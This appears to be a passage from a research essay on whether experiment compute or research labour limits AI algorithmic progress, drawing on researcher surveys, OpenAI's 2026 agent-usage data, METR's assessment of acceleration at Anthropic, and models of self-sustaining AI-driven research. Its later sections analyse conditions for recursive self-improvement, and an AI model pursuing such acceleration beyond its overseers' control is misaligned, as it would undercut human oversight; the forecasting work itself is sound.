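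Researchers who used the most compute worried most about not having enough in the future. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers who like compute-heavy methods choose compute-heavy fields and then want more compute. They conclude that compute is the main constraint for only a small minority of researchers, mostly those working on very large models. That minority includes nearly everyone who develops algorithms at a frontier lab.

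### Five lab researchers imagine unlimited help

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much research labour. The copies would run on additional chips, and the company's compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

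Most of the five researchers named the running time of experiments as the main limit on progress in this scenario. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. These limits differ slightly, because more chips would clear a backlog but do much less to shorten a single long run.

Even with this limit, the researchers expected AI to progress much faster:

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of AI progress overall | Gain from using smaller experiments where possible |
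|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× at first, 3× over the long run | 5% |
| 2 | 2–10× | 3.3× | more than from removing all bugs (1.5–2×) |
| 3 | 8–11×, perhaps far more | 20× | 10× |
| 4 | 10× | 10× at first, then about 3× | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | no estimate | 3× at first, then 5–10× | 15–20% |

The last column refers only to the experimental part of a project. The two researchers with the highest estimates of overall progress (3 and 4) also expected the most from smaller experiments. So they may have agreed with the others that big experiments are a bottleneck, but disagreed about how often a lab needs them. One interviewee warned that some techniques fail in small models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, works for GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

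They also disagreed about how much better the copies could choose and design experiments. One of them thought that near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Others expected better design to make experiments two to five times as fast. Estimates of the gain from allocating staff and chips better ranged from 5% to a hundredfold.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used these interviews for the *AI 2027* scenario. They average the researchers' overall estimates to about a fivefold speed-up. The speed-ups the researchers gave for separate improvements multiply to about 14-fold, which shows how rough the numbers are. Kokotajlo and Lifland double the fivefold figure to get the effect on algorithms alone, because about half of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which the copies would not speed up.

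We can use that tenfold figure to estimate what the interviews imply about extra compute. In the CES formula with equal weights, 900 times the labour makes research about ten times as fast if σ is 0.83. With the same σ, ten times the compute and no extra staff would make research 2.8 times as fast. If the 30 copies of each person mostly repeat one another's work and are worth only five or six people, σ is about 0.93, and ten times the compute makes research 3.0 times as fast. So people who call compute the main bottleneck can hold views that imply only about a threefold gain from ten times as much of it.

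The interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks and think the group represents people who expect fast AI progress. At least one researcher was relieved to hear that others had also named compute as a bottleneck, because "the vision of a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying". Hoping for a compute bottleneck may have influenced that researcher's answer.

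### Coding time and running time

Participants in another set of interviews from 2024 gave much more weight to engineering. Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and how much of it AI might automate, and reported the results in *Automation of AI R&D*. Four of the eight had helped develop large language models at frontier labs or for leading open-source projects.

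All eight researchers said writing and debugging code was important and very time-consuming. One had spent at least a month implementing different versions of sparse attention. Another estimated that about 70% of coding time went on fixing things after the first attempt failed. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses were crucial, although these seemed to take little time. A poor choice of topic at the start could waste all the work that followed.

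Running experiments was a major task for only two of the eight researchers, who both worked at large scale. One of them kept a spreadsheet to organise training jobs. Those who ran small experiments barely mentioned the work of running them. This agrees with a remark in the Forethought interviews that coding time usually limits small experiments. A researcher's answer about bottlenecks may therefore depend on the size of the models they work with.

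The two sets of interviews also covered different situations. Owen asked participants about their daily work in 2024, which was mostly writing code. Forethought asked its participants to imagine that copies did this work almost instantly, which would leave them waiting for experiments. However, three of Owen's participants mentioned compute as an obstacle to automation, partly because a lab might rather use its spare chips for experiments and larger models than for running AI agents.

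If coding takes up most of a project, extra chips are idle much of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a company that gives its best team all its compute instead of a fifth. They guess the team would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because it would still have to write code between experiments. With AI systems that write code far faster than people, they think the same team could work about five times as fast.

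These are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. Agents now do much of the coding at labs such as OpenAI, so an extra chip should help researchers more in late 2026 than it did when these interviews took place. Surveys from 2022 to 2024 probably understate how much compute limits frontier labs today.

### What ten times the compute would do

Hardly anyone has asked researchers directly how much faster they would go with more compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite two informal polls that did, one on Twitter with 185 responses and one on Slack with six AI safety researchers. This table converts the median answers into exponents, assuming that the speed of research rises with compute to a fixed power:

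| Source | Change in compute | Speed of research | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter poll | 10× | 1.2–2× | 0.08–0.30 |
| Slack poll | 10× | 1.18× | 0.07 |
| Slack poll | 0.1× | 0.6× | 0.22 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for frontier labs | 0.1× | 0.4× | 0.40 |
| Their extrapolation to a larger cut | 0.033× | 0.23× | 0.43 |

Greenblatt's exponent of 0.43, which he calculated "from" the survey numbers, comes from the last row. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that every researcher works 30 times as fast, which leaves each one with a thirtieth of the compute per hour. They estimate that the company would then progress 7 times as fast. That is 7/30 of the researchers' speedup, or about 0.23, which equals 30 to the power −0.43.

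The polls gave exponents between 0.07 and 0.30. Kokotajlo and Lifland raised the value to 0.43 in *AI 2027* because frontier researchers use more compute than the people who answered. The Georgetown survey supports an upward adjustment, but the size of the adjustment is a guess. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.5 is also an informed judgement, so the agreement between the two figures shouldn't add much confidence.

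The six safety researchers expected a tenfold cut in compute to hurt them far more than a tenfold increase would help. Both answers fit the CES formula if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is about 0.64 and compute has a weight of only 12%. Labs' spending suggests a weight of around two-thirds, so the poll probably covers a different kind of research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also surveyed eight friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people, compared with everyone being at the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, including 3.25 times from research taste alone. With an exponent of 0.43, a lab would need about 15 times as much compute to match the gain from taste. Because the survey compared two hypothetical companies, its results may overstate how much a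 lab could gain from talent in practice. A lab can buy more chips, but it can't fill every post with researchers as good as its best. Researchers may also overrate the skills they admire in one another.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) asked AI experts how unlimited compute would change the rate of progress. About 51% expected the rate to at least double. The rest expected a smaller effect, even though unlimited compute would also let a lab train models of any size.

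*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2024 preprint by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey, which covered 2,778 researchers in October 2023. All had recently published at top AI venues. For one question, respondents estimated how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least.

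This is weaker evidence for compute than it looks, because the answers for the five inputs were fairly close together. So many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question, and the 2025 journal version leaves the question out of its main results. The question also asked about AI capabilities in general. Cheaper computing made larger training runs possible, and respondents could have considered those runs essential without believing that extra experiments help researchers find better algorithms.

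### Statements by labs and their critics

Most public remarks about compute don't distinguish between compute for large training runs and compute for experiments. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which offers prizes for progress on abstract reasoning puzzles, said in June 2025 that AI was short of ideas and no longer short of compute. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize's Mike Knoop* (2025) summarises his view as a call for new approaches instead of bigger runs. He may be right about bigger runs, but a lab could still need many experiments to find the new approaches. For example, Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare ways of doing reinforcement learning.

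OpenAI's Sam Altman has spoken about compute mainly in connection with users and finished models, rather than how quickly researchers find better algorithms. In February 2026 he calculated that giving everyone on Earth a thousand GPUs would take 8 trillion, according to Frontier Voices' *Compute*. He also stood by an earlier claim that nobody can build a frontier model for $10 million.

By April 2026, several frontier labs had told Albergotti (2026), writing in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, that they were worried they had bought too little compute. Some had underestimated how fast demand would grow, and others had failed to secure enough electricity, chips or data centres. Such a shortage can slow research, because customers and researchers compete for the same chips, but the labs' worry is poor evidence of how much research slows.

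Liang Wenfeng's complaint about the chip embargo and Mark Zuckerberg's account of what recruits want come closer to describing what researchers need, although Liang was also talking about building stronger models. A company raising money for data centres has little reason to announce that its researchers have enough chips. Knoop has the opposite incentive, because his organisation exists to encourage new ideas.

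### Why researchers always want more chips

A researcher can honestly say "I would use more chips" even if the extra chips would add little. Suppose a team has 100 ideas and enough compute to test ten of them this month. It ranks them and starts with the most promising. The benefit of ten times the compute depends on how quickly the expected value of an idea falls as the team moves down its list:

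| Expected value of each idea | Discoveries with 10× compute | Discoveries with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all 100 | 10× | 0.10× |
| Falls with the square root of its rank | 3.7× | 0.20× |
| Falls in proportion to its rank | 1.8× | 0.34× |

In the last row, the second idea is worth half as much as the first, and the tenth is worth a tenth as much. In every row, the team has 90 untested ideas and would use all the new chips. Its backlog is the same size whether ten times the compute would produce ten times as many discoveries or fewer than twice as many.

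The difference comes from how well the team can rank its ideas. If it can't tell good ideas from bad ones, the next 90 tests are, on average, as valuable as the first ten. A team that ranks its ideas very well has already tested the best ones, so it gains proportionally less from more compute. One of Forethought's interviewees thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest. If researchers can identify most of those few in advance, the bottom row is the most realistic.

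The example also shows why the effect of losing compute is a poor guide to the effect of gaining it. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow research at frontier labs to 0.4 times its present pace. With a fixed exponent, a tenfold increase would then make research 2.5 times as fast. But if the value of ideas falls steeply enough to explain the 0.4 in this example, the increase would make research only about 1.5 times as fast.

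A real lab could do better by using its new chips for larger tests, which might show that an idea near the bottom of the list works well at scale. Researchers also get new ideas from results, so the list would not stay fixed at 100. But some extra experiments only confirm what a team already believes. One respondent to Gelles and colleagues complained that "papers are often rejected on the grounds of limited experiments". More compute would help those researchers publish discoveries they had already made.

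Researchers who report no shortage can also give a misleading picture. Another respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and said there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. People who choose projects this way seldom have to abandon one for lack of chips, but they might choose very different projects if they had a thousand times as many chips. A survey about their current work would not show this.

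## Records from inside labs as AI agents take on research

AI agents, which are models that write code, run it and check the results with little supervision, have suddenly given the leading labs a large supply of research labour. This tests whether compute limits discovery by changing the amount of labour rather than the amount of compute. If labour grows much faster than the stock of chips and algorithms improve in proportion to labour, people were the scarce input. If progress barely speeds up despite the added labour, the limit was something else, such as chips, the running time of experiments, or a kind of judgement that agents lack.

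The most detailed records come from OpenAI. Until June 2026, the company's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labour for every one of human labour. By November, when OpenAI published a second set of figures, agents were working an average of 5.7 workdays a day for each researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

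Spending rose faster than working time. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the daily cost of the median researcher's agents rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same pace in recent data. The growth started from a very low base, since OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the research department was already 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

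### How much the extra labour should help

The CES formula gives a rough idea of what to expect if we assume that an agent's workday is worth as much as a researcher's, the stock of chips stays fixed, and compute has a weight of two-thirds, as labs' spending suggests. Labour in October would then be 6.7 times the old amount, counting each researcher's own day plus 5.7 agent-workdays.

| σ | Research effort with 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher | With 5.7 | With 100 |
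|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.9× | 2.5× | 20× |
| 1 | 1.6× | 1.9× | 4.7× |
| 0.61 | 1.4× | 1.5× | 1.8× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

The first two columns are too similar to help much in estimating σ, because nobody can measure the pace of discovery that precisely. With 100 agent-workdays per researcher, the difference between 1.8 and 20 would be easy to detect. If agents' working time doubled every month from October, OpenAI would reach that level in about four months, though it would need a lot of chips to run the agents.

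### More experiments, but also more chips

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the increase came as researchers adopted Codex, its coding agent, but also that its available compute had grown significantly.

A rise in the number of experiments per researcher is hard to interpret. A lab that doubles its chips per researcher can run twice as many experiments of the same size without any agents. Agents could also double the number on the same chips by setting up experiments half as large, which might be less informative.

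Later data suggest that the number of experiments stopped keeping up with the labour. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a forum comment on OpenAI's November charts, points out that agent use had risen about 900% since July while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled out. Code changed per contributor had risen about eightfold. We would expect this if chips were the limit, since agents can write code for many experiments but need hardware to run them.

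The number of experiments may have stayed flat for other reasons. Researchers may have been running fewer but larger experiments, or dropping weak ideas before testing them. Agents also spend much of their time on other work. In January they mostly wrote research and infrastructure code, but by August they were also giving a lot of technical help and monitoring many training runs. The flat count is therefore weak evidence of a chip shortage, and even weaker evidence that discovery has levelled out.

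### Agents need chips too

Agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but it could now be anything from a trivial amount to most of the total.

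The median researcher's $2,400 a day of agent use would rent 1,200 H100-hours at $2 each. A small test on 64 chips for 30 hours takes 1,920 H100-hours, so giving up agents for less than two days would pay for one more test. That overstates the trade-off, because running the agents costs OpenAI less than it charges customers. Still, a lab has to decide whether to use its next thousand chips for agents that think up experiments or for running the experiments.

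Agents also let a lab turn extra chips into research labour. With human researchers, a lab that gets ten times as many chips has ten times the experimental capacity but the same labour. If agents could do everything researchers do, the lab could have ten times as much of both, and research effort would rise tenfold at any value of σ, before any penalty for duplicated work. Labs are still well short of full automation, but extra compute should help more as agents take over more of the research.

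### A sudden restriction on one class of models

OpenAI's records include a partial natural experiment on how much researchers want chips. On August 7, 2026, the company limited researchers' use of its Astra models to more tightly controlled environments for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

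These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the compute in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Because the restriction was not a response to how promising researchers thought their Astra experiments were, the shift is better evidence than an ordinary change of plans. Within a week, other projects were using nearly all the chips that Astra work had released, so researchers evidently had more runs ready than they had chips for.

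OpenAI did not report what the replacement runs found, so the episode provides no evidence about discoveries. Those runs may have been low priorities for researchers. If researchers needed Astra to test whether an idea worked at the largest scale, no number of experiments on other models could replace that test.

The displaced work was also unusual, because most of the Astra compute in the weeks before August 7 went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. The figures cover only reinforcement learning, and a week is too short to show whether progress suffered.

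### How good the labour is

For most research, a day of an agent's work is still less valuable than a day of a researcher's. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

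Agents' success also varies widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. Monitoring matters because an agent that catches a crashed run overnight lets a lab get more research out of the same chips. Agents also troubleshoot research infrastructure well enough that one OpenAI team stopped holding help sessions for researchers.

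In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the remaining 60% could then do the whole team's work, a rough estimate is that agents make each person 1.7 times as productive. That is far less than the growth in working time suggests, but still a large gain from a tool that most respondents barely used at the start of the year.

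Choosing what to work on remains mostly a human job. High-level planning made up very little of agents' output in OpenAI's August data, and staff interviewed for the company's November report criticised agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped to generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist still hopes the industry will slow down as the process accelerates.

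Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that the institute's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. The two best models averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones, and none met the institute's standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

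A lab that relied on such agents would get many competent variations on known methods, but could miss an important result among its own experiments. Extra chips would help it less than they would help a lab with good researchers. But Epoch AI does not train frontier models, so its tasks differ from a lab's. Anthropic's own comparison of decisions in AI research is more favourable to agents. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 Claude models.

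### What money spent on agents buys

In July 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, proposed a way to compare agents with people on optimization problems. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The budget covers wages and the costs of running the agent and the experiments.

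METR measured agents' expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from the March 2026 record and counting each 1% improvement as roughly $2,500 of human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR found horizons between zero and $3,000. An agent at the top of that range matches a person for about the first 1.2% of improvement and then falls behind.

The oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, mistook random variation for progress, and their final code was no faster than the starting point. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so current agents may well have longer horizons. METR did not test people working with agents, who could do better than either alone.

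METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. Agents quickly pick the improvements within their reach, and a larger budget then mostly goes to searching the same branches again. If that is right, adding agents or chips won't get a lab much further until the agents improve.

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's runs, even though training runs in the speedrun are short. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, because agents had constant use of four servers full of H100s and ran too many tests. But if experiments are 80% of the cost, even free agents would reduce the total by only a fifth. Experiments near the frontier cost far more, so as AI labour gets cheaper, the cost of chips for experiments should increasingly determine how much research a lab can afford.

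### Faster progress at Anthropic

Experiment counts and success rates measure activity, but a METR team investigated whether progress itself had sped up. The team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal records on models, compute and staff and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other labs' models lowered it to 1.4.

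The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the team also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

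If the estimate is right, it is evidence against the view that labour is useless without more chips. But Anthropic's researchers probably also had more chips for experiments, so the estimate does not show that labour alone was enough.

We can check the estimate against what labs spend. Suppose that half of the usual progress came from algorithms and half from larger training runs, which kept growing at the usual rate. For AI assistance to supply 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it must have made algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast. With a weight of one-third on labour and σ = 1, that would take about 14 times as much labour. Anthropic's staff reported only about a fourfold gain in productivity, which was probably an overestimate. The lower estimate, a 1.4-fold acceleration, would take about 4.4 times as much labour, which is much more plausible. If the higher estimate is correct,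 labour probably matters more than its share of spending suggests, or extra experiments contributed to the acceleration.

Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's flat experiment count should reduce confidence in METR's result, since OpenAI has agents of similar quality and should have seen a similar acceleration. The argument is weakened by the fact that the number of experiments is not a good measure of discoveries. A lab could learn twice as much from the same number of experiments if agents helped design them and caught bugs beforehand.

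### When progress would keep accelerating on its own

Better algorithms make agents more capable, and more capable agents find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this loop has to be to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips. They build on the idea equation from economics, and their condition is:

return to research × r × c > 1

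The first factor is the return to research from the economic models, λ/(1 − φ). The second, r, is the proportional rise in research effort from one more unit of AI capability. The last, c, is the number of units of capability a lab gains when the logarithm of its algorithmic efficiency rises by 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A regression of models' scores on their training compute gives c = 6.5, on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute raise capability equally. They assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, so they set the return to research at 1. The condition then holds if r is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per ECI point.

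When algorithms become twice as efficient, models gain 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 points. Ideas have also become harder to find by then, so with a return of 1 the lab needs twice the research effort to maintain its growth rate. At the threshold, the 4.5-point gain is exactly enough to double research effort. Above the threshold, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, while below it the acceleration fades.

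To estimate the real value of r, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when coding agents had little measurable benefit. The newer model scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The productivity gain is therefore ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would raise research effort only about 1.5-fold, short of the doubling needed to reach the threshold. Engineers would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive over those 16 points to reach it.

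Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think r is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, where published estimates differ widely. If research inputs still triple every year, the threshold changes like this:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
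|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.00 | 15% |
| 6× | 1.63 | 9% |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7% |

The 9% estimate is right at the threshold if progress is sixfold, and above it if progress is tenfold. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on assuming threefold progress.

However, the more discovery depends on experiment compute, the less likely agents are to sustain an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. The fourfold gain applies to people's work, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that research output rises by less because labour is only part of research. If labour has a weight of one-third, a fourfold gain raises research effort by a factor of 1.6, or about 3% per point, which is too low for every row of the table.

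Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to calculate r from labs' accounts. They multiply the share of research spending that goes to running agents by a factor for how much a more capable agent is worth compared with more agents. Older estimates of that factor range from 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, running agents would have to take up just over half of research spending for r to reach the 15% threshold. Labs have published almost nothing about the share they spend on running agents.

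The loop could also run strongly for a while and then stall. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and agents can improve only one of them. If they make that part ten times as efficient, the whole run becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and further work on that part can never make the run more than twice as efficient as it was at the start. Agents are likely to make the fastest progress where results take little compute to check, as in speeding up code. New model designs may need large runs to test, so slow progress on them could limit the overall gain.

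Tadepalli uses a different model and gets a more even result, with self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. This acceleration requires improvements in both capability and efficiency. Agents must become able to do more of the research, or the tasks left to people will limit progress. Each chip must also support more and more agent work, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread too thinly. The return on each kind of improvement must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both have wide ranges that extend below 1.

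Much of the uncertainty again comes from the rate of efficiency progress. Progress accelerates on its own in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so the 49% applies only if a lab with a fixed stock of chips can run all the experiments its growing number of agents need.
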